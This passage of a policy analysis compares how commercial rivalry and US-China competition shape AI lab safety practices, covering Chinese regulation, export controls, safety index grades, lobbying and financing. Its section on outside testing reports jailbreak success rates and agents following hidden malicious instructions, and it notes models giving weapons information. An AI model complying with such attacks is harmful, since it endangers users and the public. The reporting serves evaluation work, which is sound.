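4. Once the national office accepts the filing, the company can launch the service and must display its registration details.

The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that companies must also explain to the government how their apps work and disclose later changes, with the most influential apps getting the closest attention. It also reports that large companies have successfully lobbied to change some draft rules. The first draft of the 2023 rules, for example, would have required everything a model generated to be true and accurate, but the final version calls for companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

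The 31 risks cover political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. None of them concerns whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, break into computers or escape its developers' control. The 2024 version of the standard included an instruction for companies to pay attention to these dangers, but no test or threshold for them. A model can also pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, a rate that may be tolerable for offensive remarks but not for weapon instructions.

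The rules also exclude internal use and services offered only abroad. They regulate services rather than the models behind them, so a lab could post a model's weights on an American website without completing the process. People abroad can therefore download the model behind a Chinese chatbot without the chatbot's filters, even if the chatbot is subject to strict tests at home.

### When the state delayed a release

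China's approval process has delayed several launches. Baidu, the search company, introduced its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until August 31, when the first group of companies got approval. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that another company had failed the regulator's test, adjusted its model and passed on the second attempt, a process that took months. Both delays gave officials more time to check what a chatbot would say about politics, but did little to reveal whether it was dangerous in other ways.

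In another case the cause was industrial policy. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed its next model after repeatedly failing to train it on Huawei chips, which the authorities had encouraged it to use instead of Nvidia's. State competition was behind that pressure, since China wants to depend less on American chips. But the pressure slowed the release, and nobody used the delay for safety testing.

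There is no comparably documented case of Chinese officials hurrying a release. Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek launched its R1 model, but the coincidence doesn't show that officials chose the launch date. Releases hurried by commercial competition are easier to find. Alibaba launched Qwen2.5-Max nine days after R1, on the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most of China is on holiday. Reuters interpreted the unusual timing as a sign of pressure from DeepSeek.

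The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, Z.ai and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, about limiting foreign access to the country's top AI models. Concern about American models such as Mythos had made the issue more urgent. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, but no published rule at that stage.

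In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. Within days, the Chinese labs DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The controls would apply to foreigners who run a Chinese model on servers outside China, but not to those who use it through a website or app. That distinction matters to Z.ai, which earned about 9 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2025 by installing models on customers' own hardware in Southeast Asia.

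*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that an account linked to state television reassured companies that they could continue their commercial work "as usual". Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), thinks Beijing is showing that it can stop the outflow but is not doing so now. The controls resemble the American order against Fable 5, which also targeted foreigners. In both countries, rivalry gave officials a reason to restrict a model's spread, but not necessarily its use at home.

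### What these labs test and publish

The three Chinese companies in the index have not published safety frameworks. But in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments to test their models for safety and maintain teams to do so. These commitments contain no thresholds for stopping.

In their technical reports, Chinese labs treat safety mainly as preventing harmful answers. DeepSeek published its most detailed safety account in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after it released R1. The company rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as an early version of GPT-4o, and rated the complete service higher because a separate filter screens requests and answers. People who download R1 don't get that filter and would have to build their own. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 compares how often malicious prompts succeed against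 several open models. Alibaba has published a family of models that other developers can use to screen text for harmful content in their own products.

The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. It also credits Z.ai with some useful work on responding to incidents and on the risks of internal use. Z.ai had at least ten product-safety staff but had commissioned no outside tests.

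Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported research centre, has gone further than any of these companies. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and sets "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models and concluded that none had crossed one. Its work suggests that state backing does not by itself make Chinese developers ignore catastrophic risks.

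### What outside testers found

Outsiders can test open-weight models without asking the lab, so they have examined DeepSeek's models more freely than most American ones. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania ran an automated attack on several models using 50 harmful requests. DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of them.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Share of attacks that succeeded |
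|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | Open | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Open | 96% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Closed | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | Closed | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Closed | 36% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | Closed | 26% |

Meta's result was almost as bad as DeepSeek's, and OpenAI's two models had very different results, so a developer's country explains little of the variation in this test. The sample of fifty requests is also small, and two models that differ by two successful attacks could easily change places in another test.

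The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported larger gaps in September 2025. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of clearly malicious requests, versus 8 percent for the American models tested. Software agents built on it were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks than agents built on the American models. The testers ran DeepSeek's weights on their own servers, without the company's filter, so the results apply more to the downloaded model than to DeepSeek's own app. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which used the findings to warn against relying on foreign AI, but other researchers can repeat the tests on the same weights.

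Two models from the French company Mistral also did poorly. In May 2025 Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security, found them 18 to 40 times more likely than leading American models to give dangerous information about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Weak safeguards matter less when a model is less capable, and in 2025 the same American centre found DeepSeek well behind in hacking and software engineering. That argument is weaker now because newer Chinese models are more capable. In Anthropic's tests after the Fable suspension, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same software vulnerabilities as Fable, and The Next Web reports that the later Kimi K3 matched American frontier labs' models.

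### Why they give their models away

Open release saves computing power, which is scarce in China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. 凤凰网 reports that during DeepSeek's second funding round, the price in China of a server with eight advanced Nvidia chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most countries.

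Suppose a Chinese lab has 10,000 chips and would need 6,000 of them to serve foreign customers. If it publishes its model's weights, foreign cloud companies can serve those customers on their own chips, and the lab keeps all 10,000 for research and its home market. It gives up most of the foreign revenue but gains users who might never have trusted a Chinese company with their data.

Companies can also profit from releasing open models. Alibaba uses them to sell cloud services, while start-ups use them to attract developers quickly, according to the analyst Poe Zhao, quoted in Egypt Independent. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which wide use leads to improvements and then to wider use. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

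The state now encourages this strategy. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness". But Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi also called in the same speech for AI to be secure and controllable, and argues that the government has not decided how to balance these goals. The analysts in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) expected tighter rules as Chinese models approached the frontier.

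The order of events favours the commercial explanation. Z.ai published the weights of a large model in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and Stanford HAI notes that many Chinese labs began by building on Meta's open Llama models. Baidu's chief executive defended closed models until DeepSeek succeeded, and the company then opened its own models in June 2025. Alibaba has published the weights of some models but has only sold access to some of its strongest, such as Qwen3-Max. It would have little reason to withhold those weights if it were following a national policy of openness, but doing so makes sense for a company that sells cloud services.

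Liang gave a third reason in 2024, when he told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that a closed model offers only temporary protection from rivals, and that publishing research earns respect and attracts talent. State policy has probably made open release politically safer for companies, but the October registration process shows that they can't rely on this tolerance.

### What the index grades can show

Grades in the July 2026 AI Safety Index differ more among American companies than between the American and Chinese averages. The three Chinese companies average 0.74 and the five American ones 1.78, a gap of about one point. Anthropic and xAI, both American, are two points apart.

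| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | D |
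| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

The reviewers wrote that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulation rather than leadership by the companies, and called reliance on government guidance "complete passivity" about extreme risks. The domain grades partly support this view. Z.ai and Alibaba get their best grades on current harms, where they beat Meta and xAI, and Chinese rules require tests for many such harms. Both companies fail risk assessment, which covers dangerous abilities that the rules leave out. But DeepSeek works under the same rules and scores about half as high as Z.ai, so regulation can't explain the difference between them.

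Mistral objects that the index penalises open models. It told Axios that with open weights, "enterprises decide how they're fine-tuned and deployed" and can add the safety controls they need. The complaint is fair for at least one indicator, which measures whether a company protects its safeguards from later training, because a company that publishes its weights can hardly score well on it.

The effect on Mistral's grade is small, though. If the reviewers had weighted all nine indicators in that domain equally, a top mark instead of zero on one of them would have raised its overall score by 4.3 ÷ 54, or 0.08. Correcting for openness on three indicators, with full marks on each, would raise Mistral's score only to 0.57, and DeepSeek's score would need a similar correction. A company that releases open weights can also still publish a safety framework, explain who can stop a launch, and test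 for dangerous abilities.

Failure to answer the institute's survey doesn't explain much either. Z.ai answered it and Alibaba didn't, yet their scores differ by 0.01.

### State backing, late entry, budgets or open release?

| Explanation for weak practices | Companies that fit | Companies that don't |
|---|---|---|
| State backing | Z.ai | DeepSeek and xAI scored lower with little or no state investment |
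| Late entry | xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all founded in 2023 | Z.ai, founded in 2019, two years before Anthropic |
| Small budget | DeepSeek, Mistral | xAI and Alibaba, which have very large resources |
| Open release | DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | xAI, whose best models are closed; Meta, which scored higher after years of open releases |

State backing is the worst-fitting explanation. The index uses evidence up to June 3, 2026, before DeepSeek closed its first funding round, so the company's score of 0.47 reflects a period when it had no state shareholders. Government influence through other channels could still matter, but so far officials have mostly added checks and delays.

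Profit pressure from investors doesn't explain DeepSeek's score either. Before June 2026 it had no outside investors and little revenue, so the ownership test predicts that it would test for longer. But it published less about severe risks than companies with far more demanding owners. A wish to reach the frontier for its own sake, or for China's, would fit its conduct better.

A small budget can explain a lack of expensive experiments but not the lack of a written framework. Z.ai spent about $300 million on research and development in 2024. Employing twenty safety researchers at $300,000 a year each would have used 2 percent of that.

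Open release explains the poor results in jailbreak tests better than it explains the lack of safety frameworks. A lab can't add a filter to a model that runs on someone else's computer, but it can test the model before publishing it. OpenAI, for example, delayed the open-weight models it released in August 2025 to run more safety tests. It also trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a criminal could do with the weights.

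Late entry fits the grades best. The three companies founded in 2023 have the three lowest scores of the nine. If grades were unrelated to age, the chance of that would be 1 in 84, although testing four explanations makes it more likely that one will fit by luck. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, weaker teams take more risks when each team knows only its own ability, so a late entrant has more reason to skip precautions. This applies whether the entrant is competing for customers or against another country.

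The founders' beliefs may matter as much as when a lab was founded. People worried about an AI catastrophe started or shaped DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the institute says Mistral's leaders consistently play down the danger. xAI is a partial exception, since Elon Musk has warned about AI for years.

DeepSeek will soon provide a better test than any of these comparisons. It now has more than $20 billion from two funding rounds, along with more state shareholders and with investors who will eventually want to sell. If lack of money kept it from publishing a framework and tests for dangerous abilities, it should soon publish both. If it instead releases its next models with no more testing than before, money was probably never the reason.

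## Cases where commercial and state pressure act together

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that could reason through hard problems about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60, and anyone could download R1's weights. R1 was both a commercial and a national rival to American labs' models, and either kind of rivalry could push the labs to respond hurriedly. Evidence for the effect of either one therefore has to come from what the labs changed and when they had planned those changes.

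### How labs and officials answered R1

| Date | Companies | US officials |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 20, 2024 | OpenAI previews o3 and says the smaller o3-mini could arrive by the end of January | – |
| Jan 17, 2025 | Altman says o3-mini is finished and about two weeks away | – |
| Jan 20 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Trump revokes Biden's AI order |
| Jan 21 | OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announce Stargate, a data-centre project | Trump hosts the announcement |
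| Jan 23 | Altman promises o3-mini to free users | – |
| Jan 27 | Nvidia loses almost $600 billion in market value | Trump calls R1 a "wake-up call" |
| Jan 28 | Altman says OpenAI will bring some releases forward | – |
| Jan 29–30 | Microsoft and Amazon offer R1 to cloud customers; Microsoft makes o1 free in its Copilot assistant | – |
| Jan 31 | OpenAI releases o3-mini at 63 percent below o1-mini's old price | – |
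| Feb 6 | OpenAI shows users more of o3-mini's reasoning | – |
| Feb 12 | OpenAI drops its plan to release o3 separately | – |
| Mar 31 | OpenAI announces an open-weight model | – |
| April | – | Commerce Department requires licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China |

OpenAI's schedule for o3-mini predated R1, although TweakTown's *Sam Altman backpedals on release of o3, shortly after de-hyping 'superintelligence' claims* describes the company as quick to push the model out after R1. *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*, from the technology site BGR, points out that OpenAI had announced in December that it was aiming for the end of January, and that Altman had thanked outside safety testers three days before R1 appeared. The promise of free access is more likely to have been a reaction to R1. BGR dates it to January 23, after R1's release but before the stock market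 reacted.

In a post reproduced in Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025), Altman said OpenAI would "pull up some releases" but didn't say which. He praised what DeepSeek could deliver "for the price", called it "a new competitor", and didn't mention China. Two weeks later he postponed the biggest pending release, o3, which came out in April.

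OpenAI's changes closely match R1's features. R1 was free to use, showed its reasoning and had open weights, and within ten weeks OpenAI had moved towards all three. A cheap open model from an American company would probably have had the same effect. Microsoft and Amazon were also selling access to R1 within ten days, which suggests they saw it as a popular product rather than a national threat. Anthropic responded differently. It launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February at its predecessor's price, and Amodei argued for tighter limits on chip sales to China.

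OpenAI had said that it could not release open models partly because Chinese firms would use them to improve their own, according to Fortune (2025). After R1 became popular, Altman said OpenAI had been on "the wrong side of history" about open source, as Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported. Pastor notes that he also admitted the company had lost some of its lead. Chinese firms could still copy an open model in March 2025, but by then OpenAI was losing developers to one.

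Officials reacted much more to R1 being Chinese. David Sacks said R1 showed that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's AI order, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But Trump had revoked the order on the day R1 came out, so Sacks was citing R1 to justify a decision it hadn't caused. Lawmakers demanded tighter chip controls within days of R1's release, and the H20 restriction followed in April.

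Strong American releases have caused at least as much alarm inside the labs as DeepSeek's R1 did. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, recalls that Google's management declared a "code red" after ChatGPT, and Google announced its own chatbot about ten weeks later. Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025 after Google released Gemini 3. He postponed work on advertising and other products, and OpenAI reportedly moved up GPT-5.2. Nobody has shown that a lab similarly changed the date of a flagship model after R1. Three episodes can't settle the matter, but they suggest that R1's Chinese origin added little to the pressure on product teams.

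There is also no evidence that R1 made o3-mini's deployment riskier. Outside testers had finished before R1 came out, and OpenAI published a system card at launch. The hurried tests that April took place while OpenAI was competing with Google, Meta and xAI as well as DeepSeek.

### Citing China against regulation

Seven weeks after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI mentioned the company prominently in its lobbying. In a submission on the government's planned AI strategy, OpenAI (2025) told the White House that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document.

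Others used the same argument for different ends. Fortune (2025) quoted the launch statement of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign fund that can raise unlimited sums). Zuckerberg made his version in a long essay, which Nolan (2026) covered in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. Transformer describes the positions of Nvidia and Anthropic.

| Who | What they wanted | China argument | Commercial interest |
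|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Federal override of state AI laws | China gains from "regulatory arbitrage" | Lower compliance costs and less liability |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Freedom to train on copyrighted work | Without it, "the race for AI is effectively over" | Stronger defence against publishers' lawsuits |
| Leading the Future, August 2025 | Defeat of candidates who favour strict rules | Such rules "enable China to gain global AI superiority" | Its funders own large stakes in AI companies |
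| Nvidia, 2025 | Freedom to sell chips abroad | America "wins" by sharing its technology | Chinese sales |
| Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 | Tighter chip controls | China could overtake the US economically and militarily | Weaker competitors |
| Zuckerberg, August 2026 | Fewer limits on American models | "Restrictions" benefit "foreign labs" | Meta released open-weight models the same day |

The case that the argument is a pretext starts with this table, in which everyone cites the same rival and proposes a remedy that helps their own business. Meyer (2025) noted the disagreement in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, when the companies published their submissions. For example, Nvidia, which sells chips, calls chip controls misguided, while Meta, which buys chips, supports the controls. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*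 (2026) quotes Zuckerberg's view that the controls have slowed foreign labs and should continue.

The argument also predates any serious Chinese competition in chatbots. Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. Transformer, citing The New Yorker, reports that one official came to see this as a sales pitch. In 2018 Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors while they questioned him about a privacy scandal.

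In its submission, OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", although DeepSeek had no state shareholders until 2026. OpenAI also estimated that federal security approval takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial equivalents, but it didn't estimate how long any state safety law would delay a model. The approval delay costs OpenAI government sales, but only a delay caused by state laws would support the claim that those laws help China.

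The copyright warning looks exaggerated too. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, the largest known copyright settlement in American history, and its business kept growing. The case concerned piracy rather than training itself, but it shows that a leading lab can survive a very large copyright settlement.

Labs that warn about Chinese competition may believe the argument even though it suits them. A rule that binds only American labs does put them at some disadvantage, and Chinese models have come close enough for that to matter. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, which by its own estimate cost it in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The ban also made it harder for Chinese labs to learn from Claude, so Anthropic benefited too, but a company using China only as a talking point would probably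 have kept the customers.

The Chinese government may not be racing at all. Transformer points out that China's main AI plan concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and never mentions artificial general intelligence. Transformer's main funder has close links to Anthropic and has supported work behind the chip controls, so the article's scepticism is at odds with its funder's side of the debate over those controls. But a government's published plans don't reveal everything it wants, and DeepSeek's founder openly pursues general intelligence.

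### Four companies and one executive order

In May 2026, four American companies facing the same Chinese labs split over the 90-day draft of Trump's order on testing before release. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly called Trump to object, as did Sacks, who feared that voluntary vetting would turn into licensing. PYMNTS reports that Musk denied pressing for a delay to the order.

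Trump explained the postponement by saying, "we're leading China, we're leading everybody". But the four companies' market positions explain the sides they took better than competition with China does, since that competition should have put them all on the same side. Anthropic and OpenAI had the most capable models and already shared them with government testers, so a standard process would have been less of a burden for them than for companies trying to catch up. This explanation is imperfect because xAI agreed to government testing the same month, as Tanner and colleagues note.

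It is also unclear whether China was Trump's own reason. One source told Axios that his main reason was that he "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). He signed the 30-day version twelve days later, and the lead over China can't have changed much in that time.

In 2025, OpenAI warned that state AI laws would benefit China. In May 2026, Semafor reported that the company was seeking state regulation, with the White House's approval. OpenAI may have decided that similar laws in several states were the best it could get while Congress did nothing. That would explain why it changed its position even though China was a closer rival than it had been a year earlier.

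The argument seems aimed more at officials than at voters. Leading the Future told Axios that its candidates would help write a national framework that "wins the race against China" (*Scoop*, 2026), but its network's advertisements often don't mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's movement and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future had received $125 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, its founders, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife. Anthropic gave $40 million to an opposing group that wants more regulation.

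According to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent a combined $250 million, and most of what they spent in competitive races backed losing candidates. In late November, after defeats in the Senate and in Connecticut, the industry was still arguing for a single national rulebook (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

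Commercial lobbying can still make the rivalry between states worse, even if the lobbyists don't believe what they say. The administration's 2025 strategy opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks, a China specialist, was at a conference in Shanghai when it came out, and a Chinese participant told her that the line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

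### Public money, Gulf money and chips

Governments also affect how much cash a lab has and therefore how soon it must sell something. Stargate's backers promised to spend up to $500 billion of private money over four years, while Washington mainly offered faster permits. OpenAI wanted more government help, and in a 2025 submission it supported purchase guarantees, loans, tax credits and a sovereign wealth fund, all presented as ways to compete with China. In November 2025 its finance chief suggested a federal "backstop" for chip financing, then withdrew the remark after criticism, and Sacks ruled out a bailout.

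The industry has taken the same case to the public. Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, had about $50 million for a campaign that presents data centres as necessary to lead the world in AI, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The nonprofit doesn't have to disclose its donors.

Suppose a lab has $40 billion in cash, earns $15 billion a year and spends $35 billion. It loses $20 billion a year, so its cash lasts 24 months. The table shows how long the cash would last under some hypothetical changes.

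| Change | Yearly loss | Months until cash runs out |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 billion | 24 |
| Cheap Chinese model forces price cuts that cost a fifth of revenue | $23 billion | 21 |
| Loan guarantee saves $2 billion in interest | $18 billion | 27 |
| Lab uses the guarantee to borrow and build more, adding $5 billion in net costs | $25 billion | 19 |
| Gulf fund invests $10 billion | $20 billion | 30 |
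| Chip sales to China raise the lab's hardware costs by $1 billion | $21 billion | 23 |

A loan guarantee can therefore move the deadline earlier or later, because it makes existing debt cheaper but also encourages the lab to borrow more. At 9 percent interest, $4.5 billion a year covers the interest on a $50 billion loan. At 5 percent, it covers the interest on $90 billion. A lab that borrows the larger sum has more chips but must repay $40 billion more. State competition would then have increased the profit pressure that the government meant to relieve. A contract to sell computing power to the government is safer for the lab, unless it sets an early delivery date.

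Gulf governments have supplied capital directly. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, has backed OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic and helped to found Stargate. Such funds can usually wait longer for profits than venture investors can, which should reduce the need to rush. But Anthropic's decision to take the money shows how hard it is to refuse for a company competing with other American labs, even one worried about foreign states. In 2024 Anthropic ruled out Saudi investors on national security grounds. In a July 2025 memo to staff that WIRED published, Amodei said the company would seek Gulf investment even though it would probably enrich dictators, because staying at the frontier would be much harder without it.

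These investments also depend on the US government. In May 2025, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi that needed American licences for its chips. The US government linked such licences to Emirati investment in the United States. A lab in this position has to stay on good terms with two governments as well as its customers.

Export controls on chips shield American labs from some Chinese competition, because a lab with fewer chips can serve fewer people. The controls may also have pushed Chinese labs to develop cheaper models. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 American limits, and put the cost of the final run at $5.6 million. Scarcity gave its engineers a strong reason to economise, and the resulting model pushed down American prices. Labs want to save money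 even when chips are plentiful, though, so scarcity is probably only part of the explanation.

Commercial interests have weakened the controls in turn. The administration restricted H20 sales in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the anger of Washington's security experts. In December Trump approved sales of the stronger H200 to selected Chinese customers, for a 25 percent share. Sacks argues that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. He may be right, but Nvidia also wanted these sales, and it has since become one of OpenAI's large investors.

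### Dividing responsibility between two causes

In several of these cases one pressure works through the other, so asking what percentage each contributed can give strange answers. Suppose a lab tests its models for dangerous faults and the government then reviews them. Commercial rivalry makes the lab hurry its tests, and rivalry with another country makes officials hurry their review. A fault reaches the public only if both checks miss it, and the checks fail independently. Out of 100 dangerous faults:

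| Pressures at work | Lab misses | Review misses | Faults that reach the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50% | 60% | 30 |
| State competition only | 10% | 60% | 6 |
| Commercial pressure only | 50% | 20% | 10 |
| Neither | 10% | 20% | 2 |

Commercial pressure and state competition together let through 28 extra faults. Removing commercial pressure alone would prevent 24 of them (86 percent), and removing state competition alone would prevent 20 (71 percent). These shares add up to 157 percent because some faults would be prevented by removing either pressure.

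Commercial pressure alone adds 8 faults, and state competition alone adds 4. The other 16 occur only when both pressures are present. Removing either pressure would prevent those 16, so they are included in both shares, which is why the shares add up to more than the total.

For the shares to add up to 100 percent, those 16 faults have to be divided between the two causes. Splitting them equally attributes 16 of the 28 extra faults (57 percent) to commercial pressure and 12 (43 percent) to state competition, the same result as averaging over the two orders of removal, as with Gan's estimate. An equal split is a reasonable convention for assigning blame but the wrong basis for choosing a remedy, because a government that can remove only commercial pressure should expect to prevent 86 percent of the extra faults, not 57 percent.

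The separate shares can also add up to less than the whole. If OpenAI would have shortened its tests in April 2025 to keep up with either Google or DeepSeek alone, then removing only one of them would have changed nothing. Each would get a share of zero, even though together they caused all of the haste.

The calculation changes again if one pressure increases the other. Suppose half of the increase in the government's error rate occurred because officials accepted the lab's warnings about China. Removing commercial pressure would then also improve the government's review, which would miss 40 percent of faults instead of 60. Four faults would reach the public, so the share prevented would rise from 86 to 93 percent. Removing state competition would still prevent 71 percent.
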